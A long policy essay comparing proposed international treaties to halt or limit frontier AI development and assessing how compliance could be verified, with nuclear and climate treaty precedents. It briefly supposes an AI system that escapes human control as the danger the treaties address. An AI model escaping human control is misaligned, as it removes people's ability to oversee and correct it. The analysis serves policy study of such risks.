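Under the MIRI draft, the run would be illegal because it is a hundred times over the limit. The company could not avoid the rule by using a small undeclared cluster, since 16 H100s would need 200 years to complete the run. It also could not argue that it only wanted a better chatbot, because the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which would allow other countries to take action.

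Under Plan A, a company that wanted to train an advanced AI model would have to wait during the first pause. In the early 2030s, it could train the model in a licensed data centre if the model stayed below the ceiling. After 2035, it could not train anything more capable than the best human experts until the later pause ended.

Whether a training run of 10^26 FLOP is legal could also depend on the algorithm it uses. In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American ones are alarmed, because safety tests before release are less useful if the model can learn new abilities afterwards. The two presidents argue about it and agree to ban the method in both countries.

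Under the conditional treaty, the company would face audits. A run of 10^26 FLOP would exceed all the general compute thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues found in other proposals, which range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. If the auditors were satisfied, the company could continue training. A rival government would then see the company get a more powerful model and have to trust that the auditors were right.

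### The campaign to ban superintelligence

Some campaigners want a simpler rule that prohibits superintelligence outright. One is Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI in London. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a separate statement, quoted by Scher and colleagues, asking for a prohibition until superintelligence had strong public support and there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be safe. By December, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

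A ban is easy to explain and takes away no product that anyone already uses. It also has a loose precedent in the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed to before such weapons had become common.

But unlike an engineer who builds a laser to blind people, an AI developer cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a company could break a ban on superintelligence by accident and find out too late. A workable ban would need to limit something inspectors could measure in advance, as Miotti's own proposals do. In 2023 he and Akash Wasil suggested a treaty with a threshold of only 10^21 FLOP, which governments would review at least once a year. In a related plan, only one international laboratory could build models above 10^24 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil also want to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to provide positive evidence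 that a model is safe.

The ban states an aim, and the 15 articles of the MIRI draft are an attempt to achieve it, so the two compete less than they first appear to. Voters could support the aim without realising that achieving it might involve Chinese inspectors in Californian data centres and a list of research topics that universities are forbidden to teach.

### Would better algorithms defeat a limit on compute?

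Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at their limit of 10^24 FLOP could match a present-day run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over four years.

The technical body could keep lowering the limit, but this would not work for long. To hold capability steady for five years, it would have to reduce the limit from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which 16 undeclared H100s could reach in three days. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

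This is why they restrict research. If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress to 20 per cent a year, the same hundredfold erosion would take about 25 years. But progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone saved about two years' worth of compute. Research also needs far fewer people and chips than a large training run, so a government could break the research restrictions in secret more easily than any other part of the agreement.

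Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress partly by making research public, since a company has less reason to look for a breakthrough it can't keep to itself. In the comments below the AI Futures Project's announcement, a critic who would rather ban all new models argued for keeping research secret, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading new ideas. The project's side replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew about a very efficient algorithm, each could secretly run it.

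Openness would probably do more to build trust between the two governments, but secrecy would probably do more to keep dangerous methods away from everyone else. A treaty could start out open and become more secretive as the methods got more dangerous, but the switch would come just when the governments most needed to trust each other.

A deal that holds back algorithms while companies keep building data centres could also be dangerous if it collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the growing stock of chips to dry wood, because developers could then use all of those chips at once, and takeoff might be much faster than without a deal. Someone who already thinks catastrophe is 99 per cent likely has little to lose from this, but for someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, partly because a shortage of chips would slow takeoff, the deal could make things considerably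 worse.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country would put nearly all its data centres where the other could disable them. For example, American chips in Mongolia would stop working unless China kept sending an encrypted signal. As a less drastic safeguard, the MIRI draft would let the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

The MIRI draft also has a newer weakness, which is that Scher and colleagues designed it for a time when existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. They warned that once models could do so, governments would have to control how people used them as well as how companies trained new ones, which would be more invasive. Anthropic's claim that its model already leads about a quarter of its research suggests that models may be close to that point, even if the company's measure is generous. A treaty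 signed in 2027 would probably have to be stricter than the 2025 draft to achieve the same thing.

### What would happen to countries that refused?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. The conditional treaty also has a gap in coverage, because the safety institutes that Scholefield and colleagues list are in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, and a network of those institutes would have no authority in China.

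Even China's participation is uncertain. Plan A predicts that China would accept a deal because it is losing the race and would prefer a draw. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, replies that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and may not believe that an eight-month lag in AI threatens it. A co-author of Plan A conceded that this would weaken the argument, but said that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. Whichever country is behind tends to want an agreement more, so the best time for a treaty may be when neither government is confident of winning.

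Both plans offer other countries rewards for joining. Under the MIRI draft, only members could buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Under Plan A, members would get data centres, access to the best models and a share of the wealth. Alexander thinks the other countries' participation is not strictly necessary, because none of them could do much with AI. This is hard to believe of Taiwan or the Netherlands, because so much of the chip supply depends on them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that these countries would bargain for exemptions and security guarantees, and that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places to put data centres rather than as sovereign states.

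The MIRI draft also includes threats against any country that tries to build superintelligence. If there were credible evidence that a country was doing this, members would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, or in an emergency, a member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. That member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to seize territory. The other members would agree not to retaliate.

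Scher and colleagues defend this by pointing out that states already do it. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer virus to wreck Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Writing the rules down might make such attacks rarer and more limited. And if superintelligence would kill everyone, it is hard to see why refusing to sign a treaty should leave a country free to build it.

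But treaties do not normally bind states that have not joined them. The draft relies on an article of the UN Charter that permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not obviously an armed attack. The examples also involve strong countries attacking a much weaker one that had no nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre in China or the United States could start the kind of war that the treaty's supporters want to avoid, so the threat of a strike would be least believable against the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

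### Who would be in charge?

The MIRI draft gives most of the power to the two leading countries, the United States and China. At first, they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits for 30 days without waiting for them. The council would appoint the head, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

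This structure suits the Trump administration's objections better than a large UN agency would, because nobody could outvote the United States. It is much less attractive to everyone else. The council could amend the treaty on its own, so India or Germany might become bound by terms they never agreed to. The council would also rule on violations by consensus, so the United States and China could probably each block a finding against themselves, while smaller countries could not.

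Plan A has almost no formal procedure. It would impose a worldwide ban on practices that most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's opinion weighted by its bargaining power. The critical essay on Plan A argues that the deal is incomplete because it explains how each side could destroy the other's computers but not how they would settle a dispute before that point. A leader in Beijing might also worry that a future American president would use this power for reasons unrelated to AI. The scenario's author replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions for a better one. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers no deal, but a government would want to know the rules before giving a rival the power to damage its economy.

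Ordinary people would have reasons to worry too, because under Plan A governments could physically monitor almost all use of AI, at a time when people might rely on it for business, politics and private advice. According to the essay, the plan guarantees that companies will keep no record of users' queries, but only on computing power equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips out of a possible 100 billion, or about one part in a million. A larger share would have partial protection, but nothing in the plan would stop a government from removing it.

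Supporters of both plans reply that power would be more concentrated without a treaty. Scher and colleagues think that on the present course, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, if anyone could control it. Plan A argues that publishing research would let more companies in more countries have frontier models. Its author also said that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private use, which suggests that it could drop some of the surveillance and keep the rest.

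The strength of this argument depends on how close superintelligence is. A treaty that gives two governments too much power might still be the less dangerous choice if superintelligence is a few years away. If it is fifty years away, the surveillance would start immediately, decades before the danger it was meant to prevent.

### How would the limits end, and what would the wait cost?

Both plans are meant to be temporary. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had a record of many years of solving problems in *alignment*, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They might also require progress on misuse, unemployment and concentrated power. These conditions are demanding, and either council member could refuse to relax the limits, so a halt could continue long after most people thought it was safe to end.

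The AI Futures Project thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. It would use the delay to have huge numbers of AI systems as capable as top human experts work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Around 2040, if people had become very confident in the results, they would give aligned AI systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while humans continued to make ordinary policy. This would require far more trust in AI than any government has today. Scher and colleagues doubt the alignment step, because systems weak enough to be safe might not be capable enough to solve the problem.

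The most serious harm from waiting is that people would die of diseases that more advanced AI might have cured. Both plans would reduce this harm. The MIRI draft allows for specialised medical AI, and Alexander imagines a cure for cancer by 2035 under Plan A. But he also imagines America making only good decisions, so it would be unwise to count on that cure.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on its length, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths. A ten-year delay would then mean 300 million more deaths, equal to nearly 4 per cent of the people now alive, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 4 percentage points. A 30-year halt would have to reduce it by about 11 points. Scher and colleagues report that many experts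 put the whole risk at around 10 per cent. On that estimate, even a 30-year halt that eliminated the risk would lose slightly more lives, on average, than it saved.

This calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would favour waiting much longer. It also leaves out other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Alexander gives these as a reason to delay for decades at most, not centuries. If only people alive today count, a 10 per cent risk justifies something like Plan A's timetable but not MIRI's. A halt of several decades is justified only if the risk is much higher, as MIRI believes, or if future generations are given considerable weight.

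## Could each side check that the other complies?

Under a treaty limiting AI development, each government would want to know whether the other is using its declared data centres only as it says, and whether it has large data centres that it hasn't declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem this way.

In 2026, American and Chinese officials could probably find most of each other's large data centres and roughly count the chips. They could not yet confirm what those chips were computing without also seeing a great deal of secret material. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that determined governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice. But they found that the vast majority of methods still need years of research, so governments in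 a hurry would have to use the cruder and more intrusive ones.

| Method | What it shows | How intrusive? | Ready in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many AI chips exist and who bought them | Slightly | Partly, but there is no international registry |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Slightly | Nearly, after about a year's work |
| Satellites and power records | Where large data centres are | Slightly | Yes, for sites above about 10 megawatts |
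| On-site inspections | Which chips are in a building | Very | Yes |
| Audits of training runs | Whether a company described a run truthfully | Very, unless the audit is confidential | No, needs research |
| Sensors and network taps | Whether chips are doing undeclared work | Moderately | No, only early tests and designs |
| Chips that report their own use | How much computing each chip has done | Moderately, since it is built into the chip | No, needs years of research |
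| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Very, for the people involved | Yes, but nobody knows how well they would work |

### Counting the chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a system of chip accounts based on nuclear arms control. Every advanced AI chip would have a unique identifier, and governments would tell an international organisation where their chips were. Chips would be allowed only in declared factories, data centres, storage sites and disposal sites, or briefly in transit between them. A large number of chips at an undeclared address would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not need to prove that anyone had misused a chip.

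Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also propose inspecting chip factories to see how many chips they made and of what kind. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect tracking to work well for new chips because so few companies can make advanced ones.

Chips that have already been sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred data centres of 10,000 chips each. The number of untraced chips could grow every year that governments wait to start a registry.

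A registry also needs a way to check that chips are where their owners say they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses methods that American export officials could introduce within about a year. In one, a server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is very little compared with the price of the chips. Nvidia is developing a version of this method.

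Alternatively, an official could pick a chip's serial number at random and give the owner a day or two to send the chip to a nearby embassy. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods highly effective, and neither requires letting a foreign inspector into a data centre.

These methods would need changes before they could support a treaty. Export controls are meant to keep American chips out of China, but a treaty would have to count the chips inside China, including Chinese-made ones that no American registry covers. Chinese officials would also be unwise to rely on location servers run by Nvidia, so each country would probably want its own.

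### Can small clusters hide?

A common objection to verification is that a government can't see an algorithm, or a small group of chips in an ordinary building. The usual reply is that companies train frontier models on many thousands of chips at a time, in a few very large, conspicuous sites.

The evidence supports the reply for large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their estimate rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say nobody could completely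 rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a government had deliberately hidden, although one near the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

How much this matters depends on the treaty's limit. The next table shows how long an undeclared site would need to complete training runs of two sizes, under the MIRI draft treaty's assumptions about chip efficiency.

| H100s at the site | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Could satellites find it? |
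|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | More than 3 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | About 1 day | 4 months | Usually, unless someone hides it |
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | 12 days | Very likely |

A site small enough to escape the satellites would need years to exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but less than two weeks to exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A strict limit is therefore much harder to check from outside than a loose one, and would depend more on tracking every chip and controlling research.

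Better algorithms will strengthen the objection over time, and companies are getting better at spreading a training run over many places. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on computers on different continents. These models are small by frontier standards, and it isn't clear that the method can keep up with the frontier.

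For the next few years, each side could probably check well enough to guard against a secret attempt to overtake the frontier, though not against every violation. The AI Futures Project estimates that, under Plan A, a covert Chinese project would have less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. A reader objected that China might run such a project anyway, since a deal that slowed the United States would benefit China even if the project failed. This seems partly right, because a low chance of success deters cheating only if being caught brings a penalty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also finds, in a formal model, that cooperation is possible only if neither country loses more from the monitoring that deters a secret advance than it gains.

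### Checking what the chips are doing

On-site inspections have the strongest precedent. For two decades, American inspectors were stationed outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container big enough for a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the equivalent in Utah, as *If you can't trust then verify* describes. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly count chips and read their serial numbers.

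Inspectors would have to be alert to deception. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, in an alleged scheme that included deceiving inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment they are shown actually works.

Good AI inspectors would also be hard to keep. According to Uppsala University (2026), inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. AI inspectors would have to keep changing their methods, because AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months, whereas chemical weapons inspectors still largely use procedures from 1997.

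The bigger problem is that a banned missile is recognisable, but a rack of chips looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model. Inspectors would need some way to tell the two uses apart.

One way to check compliance is to audit training runs. While training a model, a company would regularly save a copy of it and a record of the data used since the previous copy. An auditor would then repeat a short stretch of the run on other computers and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. This would catch a company that lied about how it trained a model, but only if the company had declared the run. It also requires access to the company's code, data and model, which are among its most valuable secrets. Ansari judges that this method still needs research.

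*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a more confidential version. Devices called network taps would record the data passing through a data centre's cables. The company would keep the recordings, and the other country would receive only their hashes, short codes calculated from the data. A hash does not reveal the recording, but it would no longer match if anyone later altered the recording. Both countries would then supply computers to repeat some of the data centre's work and compare the results.

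In a separate research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on the cables entering and leaving a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent as much as the data centre itself. Monitoring the traffic between the chips inside is harder because there is much more of it. The whole system is still at the design stage, according to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*.

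#### A laboratory test

The most encouraging recent experiment used an even simpler signal, electrical current. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and took readings for 23.4 hours. A program learned the current patterns of the chip when it was idle or running an existing model, and raised an alarm when the current didn't match. The program had no examples of training to learn from, but it detected all 188 periods of hidden training in a continuous test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

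A sensor like this reveals little about what a company is working on, so it is less intrusive than an audit. But Kimpson tested one chip and a very small model, and the method works only if inspectors can trust their original recording of permitted work. If each chip in a 10,000-chip data centre had its own sensor with the same error rate, inspectors would get more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so they would have to combine the signals from many chips, which the experiment did not test.

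#### Limits built into the hardware

Inspectors could also make training impractical instead of detecting it. Chips training a large model together must exchange far more data than chips running a finished one. MIRI's experiments in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* suggest that slow connections between small groups of chips could block training while letting the chips serve customers. Inspectors could then check the connections without reading any data. However, this limit will become less useful as companies learn to train models over slow connections.

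Chips that securely counted their own operations would be more convenient than any of these methods. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying the counts. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common enough. Even if chip companies began in January 2027, they would not be widespread until between 2032 and 2035. Ansari also found that, of 20 kinds of hardware control, the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed.

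### Asking the people who do the research

Power meters and satellites can't detect a better training method, so a treaty that restricted research would depend heavily on information from people. Governments could interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues consider these the most readily available methods because they need little new technology. But how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A large secret project would have many potential whistleblowers, while a small group of researchers with a new idea might have none. Engineers who reported their own government would also need a safe place to go.

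Plan A's "total research transparency" would make much of this questioning unnecessary, because companies would already have opened their research to outsiders. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at the testing organisation METR, explains why this would help. When METR studied the risks at four AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance. It could ask whether a company used a specific worrying design, but couldn't ask the company to describe its training process in detail. The companies could also remove information from the findings, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss everything it had learned.

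If the research were open, inspectors would not have to guess which questions to ask, and rules would not need to cover every possible case. Researchers at rival companies, who know best what to look for and have a strong incentive to report violations, could point them out immediately. The post admits that opening the research would destroy very valuable intellectual property and give away much of the American lead. A more modest alternative is to place outside assessors inside the companies.

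Open research would be a very good check on participating laboratories, but it would not reveal undeclared ones. Governments would still need to count chips and search for data centres.

### Why inspections can be dangerous

Both sides in an arms race could save money by agreeing to stop. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such agreements are rare mainly because of monitoring. A government needs to see enough of its rival's military to know that the rival is complying, but that much access may also reveal where and how to attack. If the access one country needs would endanger the other, they cannot agree, even if both would prefer to disarm.

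This fear is reasonable. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The reports came weeks after American and British aircraft bombed the country.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) extends the argument to technology that has both civilian and military uses. If inspectors can't easily tell the two uses apart, they need more intrusive access. If the technology is also deeply embedded in a country's economy and armed forces, that access reveals more about both. Agreements are least likely when both conditions hold, and AI data centres are close to the worst case. The same chips can serve a bank and a military planner on the same day, and the Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A Chinese inspector with full access to one of their data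 centres might learn commercial secrets, military plans and weaknesses in American networks.

The trade-off is less severe for some checks than for others. Declaring the locations of the largest data centres gives away little, because a rival can already see them by satellite, but revealing what happens inside gives away much more.

Governments could therefore keep military computing in separate buildings and let the other side count the chips there but not see what they were used for. This would be safe only if the exempt sites were too small to be used to break the treaty. A military site with 1,000 H100s would take more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so exempting it would be a fairly small risk under a 10^26 limit but a major loophole under the MIRI limit.

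#### Learning less from each inspection

Arms controllers have solved a version of this problem. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors distinguished the two without taking them apart by using a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

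Software could do something similar for AI. Supporters of this approach point out in Lawfare that both governments can read a program in advance and confirm that it reports only what they have agreed, whereas a human inspector remembers whatever they see. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated such a system. But a demonstration between willing partners is much easier than a check between rivals, each of whom may suspect that the other has tampered with the computer running the program.

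*Treaty-Following AI* suggests building a treaty's rules into AI systems, so that a government's AI agents would refuse instructions that broke the treaty. This could be useful for rules about cyberattacks or military decisions. It is much less useful for a limit on AI development, because the other country would still have to check that the government had no second system that was less likely to follow the treaty.

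### What could governments build now?

Governments could start much of this work without a treaty, and the United States is doing some of it for other reasons. In March 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Its supporters want to stop smuggling, but Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls could also test methods for future AI agreements in practice. This may be the most likely way for the Trump administration to help build a verification system, since it would not have to support a treaty.

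Other governments could register the chips in their own countries. They already issue building permits and approve large grid connections, so they could require anyone opening a data centre above a certain size to declare how many AI chips it holds and who owns them. A registry covering Canada, Norway and Japan would include few frontier training sites, but it would give those countries common forms and trained staff, and make smuggled chips harder to hide there.

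Research on inspection methods is cheap enough for almost any government to fund. Kimpson's experiment needed one chip and a sensor, and Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers could build realistic small demonstrations of network taps from parts already on the market. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and exercises in which experts try to defeat each method before anyone relies on it. One reason to hurry, according to Ansari, is that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies make all the advanced chips, and China is working hard to change that.

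Britain and Norway have shown how two countries can practise inspections before they have a treaty to enforce. From 2007 they worked together on ways to verify that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead. In a 2009 exercise, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear power, and the British played the inspectors. Their scientists also built a detector that would show whether an object had passed the test without revealing the measurements. The two governments could practise inspecting a data centre in the same way, and invite American and Chinese scientists to look for flaws.

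## Do treaties survive when the United States stays out or leaves?

Inspectors can check a country's data centres only while its government stays in the treaty. An American president can withdraw from most agreements without anyone's approval, and Trump has often done so. Some treaties survived after the United States left or refused to join, while others collapsed. Without the United States, a limit on frontier AI would probably collapse, but rules on the use of AI could survive.

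### How the United States joins and leaves

In American law, "treaty" refers only to agreements that the Senate has approved. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, a 2018 report for members of Congress, describes the other kinds of international agreement.

| Form | How the United States joins | Does it bind under international law? | How a later president can leave |
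|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate consent, then the president ratifies | Yes | Usually alone, though scholars dispute this |
| Executive agreement | The president joins, relying on a law, an earlier treaty or his own powers | Yes | Usually alone, unless Congress has set conditions |
| Political commitment | The president makes a promise | No | Alone, at any time |

Everything Trump and Xi have announced on AI seems to belong in the bottom row, so the next president could drop it on the first day in office.

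The Senate's two-thirds rule makes it hard for the United States to join a treaty but does little to keep it in one. The Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992 without opposition. In January 2026 Trump ordered officials to leave it, which no other country has done. The exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to OKDiario's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*.

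Most legal experts think a president may withdraw from a treaty unilaterally if the treaty allows withdrawal and neither the Senate nor Congress has restricted it, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*. The courts have never settled the question. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether he had the power. Koh (2018) argues in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* that Congress should take part in leaving any agreement it substantially helped to make. That would make American promises more reliable, but presidents have not followed his view and no court has forced them to.

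Political commitments are the easiest to abandon, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran showed. President Obama treated the deal as non-binding, and President Trump left it in May 2018. The other governments stayed, but renewed American sanctions deterred companies from trading with Iran, and that trade was Iran's reward for complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits on uranium in 2019.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the international rules for leaving a treaty. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law. A country may leave a treaty as the treaty allows, or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a country may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give 12 months' notice. A serious breach by one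 party can also give the others a right to leave.

A country can sometimes leave a treaty because of a "fundamental change of circumstances", but the conditions are strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential reason for their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests this could happen to an AI treaty if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But supporters of AI treaties already discuss this danger at length, so a government would struggle to claim it was unforeseen. Negotiators would do better to address it in the exit clause.

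### The climate agreements

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for rich countries only. Five months before governments adopted it, the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate agreement that would damage the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it.

The Kyoto Protocol took effect without the United States in 2005, and the countries that remained bound by its targets broadly met them, some by buying credits from others. But world emissions kept rising, mostly in countries without targets. When Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving, its environment minister said the protocol could not work without the United States and China.

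The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country write its own emissions plan, so a government can stay without accepting targets set by others. The United States joined by executive agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden, and left again under Trump on 27 January 2026. It is the only country to have left twice, according to Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026). Nearly every other country has stayed, including Argentina under Javier Milei, whose politics are close to Trump's (The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026)).

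The agreement has survived partly because it requires so little. Finke notes that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted new plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. Climate Action Tracker, a research group cited by The Brussels Times, estimates that the American exit will add 0.1°C to global warming, and expects 2.6°C of warming by the end of the century under current policies. The Associated Press's *UN projections say world is losing ground* (October 2026) reported that the UN expected more warming than it had a year earlier and partly blamed the United States.

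Climate treaties can do some good without every large country, because each tonne of carbon dioxide that members avoid emitting reduces warming a little. But if ten AI developers stop and an eleventh builds a system that escapes human control, the ten may have achieved little more than a delay.

The United States can also penalize countries that stay in a treaty. The Trump administration has warned countries that they could face tariffs if they support carbon taxes on shipping. In October 2025, after American pressure, governments postponed a vote on such a charge by a year.

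### The test ban that never took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States signed the treaty, but its Senate voted it down in 1999. China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have also signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

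Countries have mostly kept the ban on nuclear tests even though the treaty is not in force. They carried out more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996, and have carried out fewer than 12 since then, six of them in North Korea. The treaty's organisation also runs a worldwide monitoring network.

One reason for this restraint is that each nuclear power expects the others to respond to a test. Russia's deputy foreign minister said that his country would resume testing only if Washington did so first, according to the Associated Press's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The United States also has little to gain from a new round of tests. It carried out about half of all nuclear tests to date and still has the data, so a rival with fewer past tests would learn more.

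However, a habit of restraint can end quickly. Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons again. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, told senators that the government had not decided what form a testing programme would take (Reuters' *State Dept* (2026)). The UN was still warning against a return to testing at the end of August.

The American case for testing depends on a weakness in verification. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, called the treaty "basically a fig leaf". Officials accuse China of a small secret test on 22 June 2020, which China denies. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that the monitoring network found nothing that looked like a nuclear test that day. But the network can detect only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT, and the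 treaty bans smaller ones too.

The same problem could undermine a very strict AI treaty. If it banned training runs that small hidden sites could complete, governments would keep making accusations that nobody could prove or disprove. A looser limit would forbid less but give a future president fewer excuses to leave.

### Three nuclear treaties that ended

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either party could leave if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush used this clause in December 2001, arguing that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The treaty ended six months later. The next day, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles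 with multiple warheads.

No immediate arms race followed, and the two countries had already signed a new, looser agreement on warheads in May 2002. But in 2018, President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to the American decision. A withdrawal can look harmless for years, so a government may underestimate the harm it does.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned, but the ban continued. The United States later accused Russia of developing a forbidden cruise missile and left the treaty in August 2019. Sixteen days later, it tested a land-based missile that the treaty would have banned. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles without limit.

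New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although both countries said they were still keeping to the treaty's limits.

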